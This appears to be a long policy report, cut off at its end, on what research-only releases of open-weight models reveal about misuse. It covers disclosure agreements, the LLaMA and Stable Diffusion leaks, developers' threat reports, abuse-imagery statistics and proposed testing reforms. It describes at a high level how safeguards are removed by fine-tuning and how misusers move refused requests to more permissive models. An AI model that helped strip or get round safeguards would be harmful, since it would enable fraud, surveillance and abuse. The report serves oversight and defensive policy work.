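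Malicious recipients have an incentive to hide the weaknesses they find, at least until the public release. If they report one, the developer may fix the model or decide not to publish the weights. Once the weights are public, malicious users have less to lose by sharing what they know.

Even honest researchers don't report everything. Some have signed contracts that restrict them, and others worry about lawsuits, losing future access or the danger of publishing details.

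### What the agreements let a misuse researcher do

Solaiman and colleagues summarise OpenAI's agreement with its GPT-2 partners. Under that agreement, a partner approved to study extremist propaganda could presumably fine-tune the model to write some, but could not publish the fine-tuned model without permission. If the same partner wanted to study phishing and its contract did not list that use, it would have needed OpenAI's consent first.

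Partners had to send OpenAI each manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher and get written approval to publish. OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. That protected most research from interference, but research on misuse is the most likely to raise safety concerns. OpenAI also limited its own liability but not the partner's, terms that a university's lawyers might not accept.

Meta's *OPT-175B License Agreement* (2022) did not require researchers to report their findings or submit their papers for review, but it limited what they could test. It banned several fields of work, including research relating to surveillance, so a team could not study whether the model would help a government monitor dissidents. It also forbade recipients to "circumvent or remove any security or protection used by Meta", to bypass usage restrictions, or to enable functions that Meta had disabled.

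Read literally, that clause prohibits training away a model's refusals, with no exception for safety research. It could also be read more narrowly, because its wording resembles older rules against breaking copy protection. The question hardly arose with OPT-175B, which had no added safeguards against toxic output. Meta released a later family of models, LLaMA, to approved researchers first, in 2023. The *LLaMA License Agreement* repeats the clause and also bans uses that export laws prohibit, such as work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A researcher measuring whether a model would help a novice make a virus would probably want legal advice before starting, even though the researcher is not building a weapon.

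| Term | GPT-2 agreement | OPT-175B and LLaMA licences |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted research | Uses listed in the partner's contract | Non-commercial research outside the banned fields |
| Removing safeguards | Depends on the listed uses | Apparently forbidden |
| Reports to the developer | Every four weeks, and at the end | None on research findings |
| Publication | After a 30-day review, with written approval | No review |
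| Legal costs | Partner's liability is unlimited | Recipient covers Meta's costs from claims over its use |

Under both of Meta's licences, any breach ends the recipient's rights automatically. A researcher who removed a protection and then reported how easy it was might therefore be admitting to a breach. A malicious recipient would ignore the clause, so in misuse research it mainly discourages the people who would have told Meta what they found.

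### Secrets kept from the public

Non-disclosure agreements usually stop researchers from telling the public what they found, but not from telling the developer. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the reward programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic run for jailbreaks related to weapons. Participants in both must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic's forbids them from disclosing jailbreaks without the company's consent, even those it has fixed.

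These agreements can still keep information from a developer. Some skilled people refuse to sign, and the developer never hears from them. It is also unclear whether a participant who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may tell the other companies. A developer preparing an open-weight release could therefore miss a known attack because the person who found it had signed a rival's agreement.

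Developers and evaluators can work closely together without agreeing on who may publish the findings. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to letting independent evaluators work inside their companies, but *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that tensions over publishing findings have already arisen. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a possible arrangement in which evaluators share everything with the developer, which can block publication but must disclose the review's purpose and dates. Outsiders judging the developer's release decision would then know much less than the developer.

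Medical research shows how common such terms can become. Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, examined the protocols of 647 clinical trials with industry involvement, approved between 2000 and 2003. Of the 456 that mentioned a publication agreement, 86% let the company block papers or at least review them. The researchers could not reliably tell which agreements allowed blocking and which allowed only review. Nearly three-quarters of the published articles on trials with known agreements did not mention them. AI research papers may likewise have been subject to restrictions they don't mention.

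Surveys give some idea of how often scientists hold back unwelcome results. *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA* (Kneller, Mongeon and colleagues, 2014) cites a survey of more than 2,000 academic life scientists. Of these, 20% had delayed a publication by more than six months, and 28% of that group, or about 6% of the total, had done so to slow the spread of undesired results. In a 2006 survey, 5% of American life scientists with industry funding reported such a delay, compared with 1% of those without it. Respondents may not admit to this, so the true figures could be higher. These figures are also only a rough guide to AI researchers, for whom there seems to be no comparable survey.

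### Fear of lawsuits and lost access

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) argued that AI companies' terms of service discouraged honest testing. The terms banned jailbreaks and other attempts to produce harmful output, whatever the tester's purpose. To the group's knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing works.

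The group asked companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules, which usually means keeping a flaw confidential for about 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts, and to allow an appeal if it did. The company could not be the only judge of good faith. Researchers would still be subject to criminal law.

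The evidence that fear had suppressed research came mainly from informal discussions among the group and its colleagues. The group acknowledged that these discussions left out people who had been too worried to start research. Its account is therefore good evidence that fear suppressed some research, but not of how much.

Holding the weights removes one of these fears, since no company can suspend a model on a researcher's own computer. Longpre and colleagues gave this as a reason for the popularity of Meta's Llama models among testers. But recipients may still want the next model, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that assessors who depend on a developer's goodwill for future access may feel pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that could jeopardize it. They can feel this pressure without being threatened, and the developer might not know about it. Some developers have been more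 direct. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) reports that some AI researchers have been told to redact parts of their work.

Companies have adopted parts of the 2024 proposal. OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft, though Longpre and colleagues found the scope somewhat unclear. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that pay people for finding flaws, published a standard promise for its customers. Those who adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to sue over it, and to support researchers if someone else sues.

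HackerOne's promise covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. A developer may own the rights to a model, but it doesn't control a copy on a university's computers, so recipients of weights might not know whether the promise protects them. A licence like Meta's would make them even less sure.

### Whether a report reaches anyone

Researchers who are willing to report a flaw may have nowhere to send it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, read the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems. Jailbreaks were mentioned eleven times, and in eight of those cases the policy excluded them. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is a sensible reason to exclude jailbreaks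 from a programme meant to protect users from attackers, but it doesn't apply to misuse, where the user is the attacker.

Some reporting channels have opened since then. In March, OpenAI launched a public programme for reporting risks of abuse that are not security flaws (OpenAI, 2026), although ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that it excludes general jailbreaks. Anthropic now accepts reports of hacking-related jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 from anyone, without a non-disclosure agreement. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, researchers may publish once they have agreed on timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected companies. Anthropic's programme does not pay for reports or cover biological or chemical weapons.

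A channel is useful only if someone reads the reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that companies may avoid acknowledging such reports because a record of known risks could help someone sue them. They are speculating about motive, but a developer that ignores its inbox will know about few of the reports researchers send.

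A second proposal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), dealt with this problem. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, it set out a way for outsiders to report flaws and track whether developers address them. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, says that the paper's 34 authors also called for legal protection for researchers and better coordination between the organisations that receive reports.

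Several of the same people then built a reporting tool. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that only three allowed anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. The new tool requires six fields and can prepare one report for several recipients, which would suit a flaw in an open-weight model that many companies have built into products. However, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) said in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that the tool could deliver reports to only a few organisations when it launched in July 2026.

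### Dangerous details and unpublished failures

Researchers sometimes withhold details so that nobody can copy an attack. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on using language models for hacking and found that half withheld their code or prompts. In those papers, the audit found no other concrete precaution, such as privately reporting a flaw to developers who could fix it.

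*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that an exception for hazardous information can become a pretext for selective secrecy. It proposes a public log that lists the kinds of material withheld, who made the decision and when they will review it. A developer could then at least see whom to ask about the withheld material.

The law discourages people from testing for some kinds of misuse. A tester who gets an image model to produce sexual images of children may be committing a crime, whatever the purpose, and a company's promise not to sue would not prevent a prosecution. Only one of the 12 reporting systems in the *FLARE-AI* survey gave guidance on such material. So the lack of reports from researchers about this common form of misuse offers almost no reassurance.

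Failed attempts are the least likely to reach the developer, because journals favor positive results and researchers advance their careers by publishing them. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison in psychology in which 96% of standard papers reported a positive result, compared with 44% of papers that journals had promised to publish whatever the study found. Some of that gap may reflect differences in the questions researchers chose. In one branch of machine learning, *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) found that 220 of 232 abstracts that described results mentioned only positive ones, and none mentioned only negative ones.

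A team that attacks safeguards succeeds by breaking them, while a team that invents a safeguard succeeds if it holds. If teams mostly publish their successes, the published record can make attacks look easier than they are and defences look stronger than they are. When two teams report that they removed a model's safeguards, the developer knows that removal is possible, but not how many other teams tried and failed. When no team reports anything, the developer can't tell whether teams tried and failed or nobody tried.

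### Reading a stage that produced few reports

A small number of reports could mean that the model has few problems, that researchers searched little, or that they disclosed little of what they found. In the earlier example, silence from a capable team lowered the probability of a weakness from 50% to 17%. This calculation is based on the team being certain to look and to report any weakness it found.

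Now suppose there is only a 50% chance that any team looks for the weakness. A team that looks would still find it 80% of the time if it exists, but would then have only a 60% chance of reporting it before the release decision. The chance of a report is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 24%, so 76 out of 100 models with the weakness would have no report. Assuming no mistaken reports, neither would any of 100 models without it. The lack of a report therefore lowers the probability of the weakness only from 50% to 43% (76 of 176), although the researchers are as skilled as before.

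Unless a developer has a record of what researchers tried, it should start by assuming that they searched little for misuse. That assumption fits the evidence for OPT-175B, since few of the projects Meta described concerned misuse and the licence did not require recipients to report their findings. OpenAI was better placed with GPT-2 because its partners gave it regular updates, in which they could also report searches that found nothing.

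Few reports are better explained by researchers withholding findings than by a lack of problems if the developer knows that capable people searched but its terms punished them for reporting, or if they publish old findings soon after the release. The developer can conclude that the model has few problems only if competent teams looked for them, had enough time and were free to report what they found. Even then, the conclusion covers only the model's capabilities and safeguards, since a recipient who was misusing the model would have stayed silent under any of these terms.

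## How models have been misused in practice

Developers have to look beyond the research-only stage for evidence of misuse. Some comes from models that reached unvetted people. More recent evidence comes from companies that monitor their own hosted models and from organisations that search the internet for illegal material.

### Two leaks and an open "research" release

Stable Diffusion makes pictures from written descriptions. On 10 August 2022 its developer, the London start-up Stability AI, announced that it would give the model to about 1,000 researchers, and on 22 August it released the model to everyone. According to the technology news site ActuIA, the model leaked before the public release, and users of 4chan, a largely anonymous message board, used it to make nude and pornographic images of well-known people. *Incident 314* in the AI Incident Database dates this misuse to 17 August,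 a week after the announcement. The entry relies on a single TechCrunch article, which makes the date and details less certain.

More than 10,000 people had already tested Stable Diffusion through a server on the chat service Discord. Stability AI could presumably see requests made there, which gave anyone who wanted to make pornography of an actress a reason not to use the server. With the leaked files, people could run the model privately on a home graphics card and switch off the filter that Stability AI supplied to block offensive images. They could not easily make such pornography with the best-known alternative, OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which had a filter against making pictures of public figures.

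Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and approved researchers' access case by case. A week later, someone leaked the model by posting a download link on 4chan, and copies spread quickly, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Meta asked for the link's removal, but Guzman (2023), in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I*, reported that it would not give up its open approach to research. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst position, with a model still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it.

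Siegel (2023), in *‘RedPilled AI’*, reports that 4chan users then wrote guides to installing LLaMA, and that within two weeks some had altered it to produce antisemitic conspiracy theories. Others built chatbots that caricatured a Black woman and a young left-wing activist, or that wrote violent sexual stories. In 2019, by contrast, OpenAI monitored similar forums and found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but few signs that they were doing it.

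Siegel's evidence consists mainly of posts and screenshots, which don't show how many people took part or whether the chatbots changed anyone's views. Some users built the same kinds of character with Character.AI, a public hosted service, so part of this misuse could have happened without the leak. CyberScoop had warned about spam and disinformation, but the people Siegel describes seem mostly to have been entertaining one another. Middlebury's experiment with extremist essays had not tested whether extremists would want a chatbot to mock the people they hate.

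Microsoft's VibeVoice turns a script into up to 90 minutes of speech in as many as four voices. The project's page, *VibeVoice* (2025), describes the model as intended for research and development, but anyone could download it, not only vetted researchers. Microsoft published the speech-generating code on 25 August 2025 and removed it 11 days later, after discovering that people had used it "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". Microsoft did not say what they had done or how many people were involved. The page still links to the model's weights, so removing the code made VibeVoice less convenient to use but did not take it away from anyone who already had it.

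VibeVoice shows that labeling a model for research does little to prevent misuse if users aren't vetted. It also shows that a developer can learn of misuse within days of making a model public, although Microsoft learned of it too late to prevent the release.

### Why leaks are not clean experiments

After a leak, approved researchers and unvetted strangers have the same files at about the same time. For several reasons, comparing the two groups still provides much weaker evidence than a natural experiment would.

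Nobody counted the people who downloaded the leaked models, so a developer can learn what people did with them but not how common each use was. If observers had found ten people making sexual images of celebrities, that would be 1 in 100 users if there were 1,000 in total, but 1 in 10,000 if there were 100,000.

The people who used the leaks also differed from the later public. Someone who downloaded a leaked model from 4chan in its first week was probably better with computers than the average user and more inclined to break rules, so misuse was probably more common in this group. But 4chan users also like to show off their results, while a fraudster or a man making sexual images of a former partner would keep his to himself. Judging the public by these early users therefore exaggerates the rate of misuse, but it also misses some of the misuse that people conceal. Nobody knows the size of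 either error.

Misuse by the public was also easier to observe than misuse by approved researchers. Journalists and researchers could read 4chan, but nobody could read what approved researchers typed into their own copies of the model, which partly explains why there are no similar stories about them. VibeVoice had no vetted group to compare with the public.

The leaks are good evidence that some people had plainly harmful aims and could act on them within days. They also show that a developer can't count on a research-only stage lasting as long as planned. LLaMA's research-only stage ended after a week, leaving Meta with the misuse that comes with a public release before it had chosen when to release the model or how to monitor its use.

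### Who misuses hosted models, and for what

Companies that host models can observe some misuse directly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training one model on another's answers). Those responsible included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware companies, propaganda institutions and individuals with political motives. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new and says they "aren't typical misuse".

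Many of these people already had expertise, equipment or paying customers, unlike the unskilled people working alone in the uplift trials. They used Anthropic's model Claude to do work that would otherwise have needed more staff. A consultant in Mali, for example, used it to design a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. A weapons group in Yemen used it in place of software engineers to write guidance software for a rocket. The group already had a rocket to test, and the test launch appears to have failed.

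Some of the activity Anthropic reports is not misuse in the ordinary sense. Its five biological cases involve working scientists whose research could help treat or cause disease, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. It banned some of their accounts for using Claude from countries where it does not offer the service. Anthropic also accuses seven Chinese developers of distillation, but they are its competitors, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. A count of banned accounts would therefore mix serious harm with breaches of a company's rules.

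Most operations used AI alongside other tools. One Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 invented characters, all run by Claude, talked to at least 25,000 people. A model from another company suggested replies to paid human workers, who also took the video calls that would have exposed a machine, and an image model made the profile pictures. A red team testing Claude alone could have found that it would play a flirtatious character, but that would have looked like ordinary role-play. According to Anthropic, the deception was not visible in any single conversation.

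OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) reports similar findings. One network, very probably in Cambodia, ran a romance scam aimed at Indonesian men. It bought social media advertisements and used a chatbot to talk to victims first, then passed them to human staff. Some workers also used ChatGPT for office tasks, and at least one gave his occupation as "scammer" when he asked for tax advice. A second scam offered false legal help to people who had already lost money to fraud, and its most common use of ChatGPT was translation. Testers looking for dangerous capabilities would have had no reason to worry about a model that translates well.

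### How much harm an operation does

A few operations reached very large numbers of people. The Malian system monitors about 25 million SIM cards, though Anthropic attributes its design work to a single subscriber. A lone French-speaking activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets connected with European politics, and published a service for looking up members of a political movement by name. For harms like these, the share of users who misuse a model is a poor guide to the total damage, because one misuser in a million could do more harm than hundreds of others.

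The amount of material an operation produces can be equally misleading. An advertising agency in France used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, but few real readers responded to most of the material Anthropic found. Across nine influence operations, material reached the most real people when state media, including radio and television, carried it. OpenAI found that some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. It thinks the popularity of the accounts that posted them mattered more than the use of AI.

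Cornell's surveys of GPT-2's readers tested whether people believed an article, but these findings show that most propagandists struggle to get anyone to read one at all. A model that writes slightly better does little to solve that problem. The surveys could not have revealed this because the researchers paid people to read the articles.

Threat reports are much weaker evidence of uplift. Anthropic judges how far AI increased the speed, scale and depth of each operation, but it has no comparison group of similar criminals working without AI. It says that none of the hacking cases depended on a completely new technique and that AI mainly reduced the labour needed. That is plausible, particularly when one person attacks dozens of organisations, but it remains an estimate. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial did measure the difference that AI made, but its participants were not trying to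 harm anyone.

### How misusers adapt

Researchers usually test one model at a time and record a refusal as a success for that model's safeguards. But people who want to misuse a model can try another if the first refuses. Anthropic found a service for life scientists in countries where Claude is unavailable. When Claude refused a sensitive request, the service passed it to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the operator's accounts in May 2026, and the operator was back within days.

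Another scientist, who was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, used two of Anthropic's weakest models because filters on the stronger ones blocked the research. Anthropic estimates that the weaker models helped mainly with clerical tasks. The safeguards limited how much the models contributed to the work but did not stop it.

OpenAI found that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The same user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The reports described a wider effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, parts of which used AI models that the operators ran on their own machines.

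The case is rare evidence of how people misuse downloaded weights, and OpenAI found it only because the user also brought some of the work to a hosted model. Anthropic found two cases in the same way. The Malian system runs entirely on local models, so banning the consultant ended his design work but didn't stop the system. In the other case, a Chinese military researcher connected software for planning attacks on air defences to a model on an internal network while also using Claude.

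Developers of open-weight models should expect some of this displaced demand. People whose requests a hosted model has refused already have a purpose, and often the skill to set up an alternative. Displacement also complicates estimates of marginal risk. Another open-weight model adds little if refused users can already switch to an adequate one, unless the new model is clearly better at their task, which gives them a strong reason to adopt it. Capability tests can help show which is the case, provided the developer knows which tasks people are being refused.

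### Abuse imagery and altered models

Observers can count the output of one kind of misuse, AI-generated sexual images of children, even when people made it in private. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation, finds sexual images of children online and works to remove them. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos for 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, compared with 13 the year before. According to the news report *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026), the IWF assessed another 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, about 40% more images than in the whole of 2025.

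The growth is real whether it is measured from 2024 or 2025, but its size depends heavily on the starting year and on where analysts happened to look. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) puts the growth in the combined total for 2025 at 14%, which implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them still images. If the IWF counted the same way in both years, the number of still images fell by about a third in 2025 while the number of videos rose sharply. The monthly figure for early 2026 would then be nearly three times that of 2025, but only about 1.8 times that of 2024.

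AI-generated material is still a small share of confirmed child sexual abuse imagery. The IWF confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse imagery of all kinds in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). Of these, 491 contained realistic AI-generated material, or about 1 in 640, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The true share is probably higher, because analysts must sometimes mistake AI-generated images for photographs. The IWF says they often recognise an image as artificial only because they already know the victim it depicts.

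British children can use a service called Report Remove to get sexual images of themselves taken down. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports in which the child believed someone had faked or altered the image, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Some of the images may have been made with ordinary editing software. Many children will also never report what happened, so the figures are better evidence of a rise than of the total number of cases.

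None of these totals separates downloaded models from hosted ones. But Casper and colleagues also report that altered open-weight image models are the most common tools for making such material, so the imagery is the clearest evidence of what the public does with downloadable weights. Vetted researchers could hardly have supplied this evidence. Making such images now takes less skill, and the IWF has found single applications that do what once took several tools and some technical knowledge.

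Misuse of language models leaves less visible traces, so researchers look at the altered versions that people share. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that other researchers have found versions trained for malicious tasks. The developer of a popular model should therefore assume that someone will remove its safeguards and post the result.

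The number of altered models is much weaker evidence of how many people misuse them. Someone who downloads a model that never refuses might write violent fiction, test computer security or be tired of pointless refusals. One copy may have a single user or a hundred thousand, and a person who downloads it once can use it for years without anyone knowing. Public hosting sites show the supply of altered models and give some idea of the demand, but they don't show how people use the models on private machines.

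### Criminals who pass for researchers

One hacker in Anthropic's report stole data from a software company and its customers. The hacker also claimed to have received legitimate payments of $2,000 and $5,000 through HackerOne's reward programmes for reporting security flaws to two companies that they had broken into and extorted. This is the hacker's own claim and may be invented. If it is true, the same person acted as both a helpful researcher and an extortionist towards the same companies.

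This complicates vetting because developers would hope to see a record of paid, confirmed reports when a security researcher applies. It also casts doubt on the idea that malicious recipients will stay silent, since someone who finds two weaknesses in a model might report one for the reward and keep the other secret. A useful report is good evidence of a weakness but weaker evidence that its sender can be trusted with the weights.

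Larger rewards might persuade some people to report more, but the sums the hacker claimed are small compared with what extortion can bring in. Another group in Anthropic's report sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data. A reward of a few thousand dollars adds to such people's income without giving them a reason to stop.

The hacker is only one case, so we can't infer from it how many security researchers commit crimes. But other people in the report would also have looked respectable on an application form. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations were undergraduates at a university in Hunan, and one of them was being interviewed for a job at a security company. The biologists had grants and worked at real institutions. A developer that checked only affiliation and professional record might have approved several of these people.

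Attackers can also reach a model through honest recipients. Anthropic describes groups that try to reach restricted models through AI suppliers, evaluators and programmes for trusted users. One Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, trying to reach an unreleased version of Claude, but failed. Anthropic could have closed a stolen account, but a group that stole weights from a university during a research-only stage would keep them, and the university might not notice the theft.

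### What each observer misses

A provider sees only what happens on its own service, which is usually only part of an operation. Anthropic could follow the dating apps' conversations but not the work done by other companies' models. It says it can no longer observe an influence operation once the material leaves its platform, and then relies on public sources to judge the effect. OpenAI's figures for the romance scam suggest hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day, but they come from what the scammers typed. OpenAI could not verify them, and scam workers may exaggerate their results to please a supervisor.

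Providers also detect careless users more easily than careful ones. Anthropic observes that openly malicious requests often come from unsophisticated users, because a capable user can make each request look harmless. Several groups split their work into small pieces for this reason. Detected cases therefore probably understate the skill of the people who misuse models, and any figure for total misuse would be a minimum.

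The choice of which cases to publish adds a further bias. A collection of the most notable operations can't show how common misuse is. Both companies also sell hosted access, and reports of misuse that they detected and stopped make that product look good. The larger number of published cases involving hosted models therefore doesn't show that these models attract more misuse than open-weight ones. These biases are no reason to doubt the individual cases, some of which outside investigators have partly confirmed.

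For open-weight models, nobody has even this partial view. Casper and colleagues note that the many altered and redistributed versions make it hard to trace who is responsible for a harm. The best evidence is indirect and comes from images that surface online, altered models that people post, and remarks by users who also have an account with a hosted service. A criminal who downloads a model, uses it alone and produces only text or code may leave none of these traces. Finding no misuse of a particular open-weight model is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

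### Where researchers looked and where harm appeared

The harms that observers report overlap only partly with those that researchers have studied most.

| Harm | What researchers mainly studied | What observers have found |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | Whether readers believe it, and whether a model can imitate extremists | A great deal of material that few people read, unless state media carry it |
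| Hacking | Practice challenges and simulated networks | Individuals and small groups attacking many organisations with familiar methods |
| Biological weapons | Whether novices can plan or carry out laboratory work | Working scientists doing research that could serve either purpose |
| Sexual imagery | Very little, partly because the tests can be illegal | Thousands of images and videos a year |
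| Fraud | Not a main subject of the GPT-2 or OPT-175B projects | Organised businesses using AI to translate and to talk to victims |
| Surveillance | Forbidden under Meta's OPT-175B licence | Governments and their contractors tracking dissidents and whole populations |

Researchers came closest to predicting misuse in the case of hacking. Tests on practice systems showed that models were becoming more capable, and criminals and spies later used such models for break-ins. But the tests did little to show how attackers would use them. In Anthropic's cases, people still chose the targets and decided how to profit, while AI did much of the work in between. A capture-the-flag challenge tests only that work, because it supplies both the target and the goal.

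Despite the mismatch, researchers had reason to study biological weapons. An epidemic could kill so many people that even a very small chance of one deserves attention, and a few years without an attack are poor evidence about such a rare event. Their neglect of fraud, surveillance and sexual imagery is harder to defend, because these harms are common and need no scientific breakthrough.

Developers have begun to change what they test in response to the misuse they observe. Anthropic says it first identified people using Claude for conventional weapons after its previous threat report, in November 2025. Alongside the September report, it developed new tests of how well models can find a person from fragments of information or engineer drones to hit a moving target.

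Its biological cases point to a different kind of gap, in what tests measure. Anthropic designed its filter to keep novices from getting help with known biological weapons, and most uplift trials measure that same danger. Two of the five cases involved scientists redesigning toxins and venoms, and the filter let most of their work through, as Anthropic intended. Neither a trial with novices nor a test of the filter against known weapons would have measured how much the model helped these scientists.

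## How a research-only stage could tell more about public misuse

A developer can change what researchers do during the research-only stage so that their tests better match how people misuse models. But to learn how often people misuse a model, the developer has to give unvetted people access while it can still monitor their use.

### Naming the threat actor before testing

Zhang proposes that developers use the six attributes to describe the threat actor they are worried about before they design a test, and commit to that description. Researchers in medicine and economics do something similar when they publish their analysis plan before seeing any results. Without that commitment, a developer whose expert testers succeed and whose student testers fail can decide afterwards that only the students mattered.

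The description affects who takes part in a test and what they do. Zhang's radicalised graduate researcher already knows the science, so Zhang suggests recruiting people with doctorates and testing whether the model helps them plan. The small criminal group knows little about its targets, so a better test for that case would measure whether the model speeds up research on those targets over several sessions. A developer that described both as "moderately capable" might have used the same test for each.

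Anyone who reads the results can then tell which attackers they apply to. Zhang also wants an outside body to check that tests match the descriptions and to record both in a public registry, which would show the kinds of attacker that nobody has tested for. But a description doesn't show how many such attackers exist, and developers can only describe attackers they have thought of. Zhang's taxonomy covers weapons of mass destruction and hacking, so a registry built on it would have no obvious place for romance scams.

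### Novices, altered copies and existing tools

Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four groups. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on one machine, professional teams can re-engineer it, and well-resourced actors have expertise and computing power comparable to those of the model's original developer. Tse and colleagues think the interaction between these groups matters more than any one of them, because ordinary users can download copies that a professional team has altered.

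Researchers could imitate that whole route during a research-only stage. An expert team would alter the weights, and novices would then try the altered copy on computers the team controls. This would show what an ordinary user could do some months after release, once somebody else has removed the refusals. The novices would never hold the files, so recruiting 200 of them would add little risk of a leak. Because they would be paid volunteers doing an assigned task, their success rate would not measure how many people would choose to attempt it.

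The same tests should include models that people can already download, and the testing should finish before the weights are made public. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, completed its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, three weeks after the weights became public. It judged the model's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out in February. The assessment was useful to defenders but came too late to influence the release.

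Whether a model looks like a large advance depends on which models it is compared with. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% in Z.ai's own tests. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, two leading closed models scored 76.5% and 78.0%, while Kimi K3, an open-weight model, scored 32.2%. GLM-5.3 thus scored well below the closed models but far above Kimi K3. For a criminal who expects hosted providers to ban them, the relevant comparison is with Kimi K3. That comparison goes out of date with every new release, and it measures how much the model could add to an attack rather than how many attacks there will be.

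### Paying for misuse research and recording failures

Few of the OPT-175B projects that Meta described concerned misuse, but a developer can get more research on misuse by funding it. Thinking Machines has announced grants for work that strengthens defences against misuse. A developer would learn more about whether to release a model by funding researchers to attack it, particularly if the grants covered fraud and surveillance, which researchers have neglected. The recipients would need legal protection and enough money to have resources similar to those of real attackers.

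Paid researchers tend to study what their funder asks them to, and a developer that wants to release its model may not ask about the most awkward subjects. An independent panel could choose the projects instead. Even then, a funded study of fraud would show how well the model helps a fraudster, but not how many fraudsters there are.

Developers could also require teams to report failed attempts as a condition of access. Each team would record what it tried, how much time and money it spent, and whether it succeeded. The developer could then distinguish a thorough search that found nothing from no search. It would still have to judge how capable the team was, and a malicious recipient could file a false report.

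### Deciding in advance what would stop a release

A developer that has already announced a model will be tempted to explain away bad results. It can resist this better if it has said beforehand which findings would stop or delay the release. Tse and colleagues sort models into a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for restricted or staged release, and a red zone for suspended release. The zones tie the assessment to a decision, but their boundaries depend on an overall judgement about the model, its likely users and how well society could cope. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it has not yet settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, or what should pause the process. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for such decisions in 2025.

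KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August 2026, after a two-week delay. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. That is a real step, but a fixed delay differs from a stopping rule, which also sets the conditions for extending the delay.

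Under a stopping rule, a developer might postpone release if any team spending under $10,000 gets the model to complete a practice attack that no downloadable model can complete, or if fewer than three teams report having tried. The second condition would keep the developer from treating a lack of research as a good sign. The developer could still break its own rule, and the rule would not measure how often the public would misuse the model.

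### Watching unvetted users

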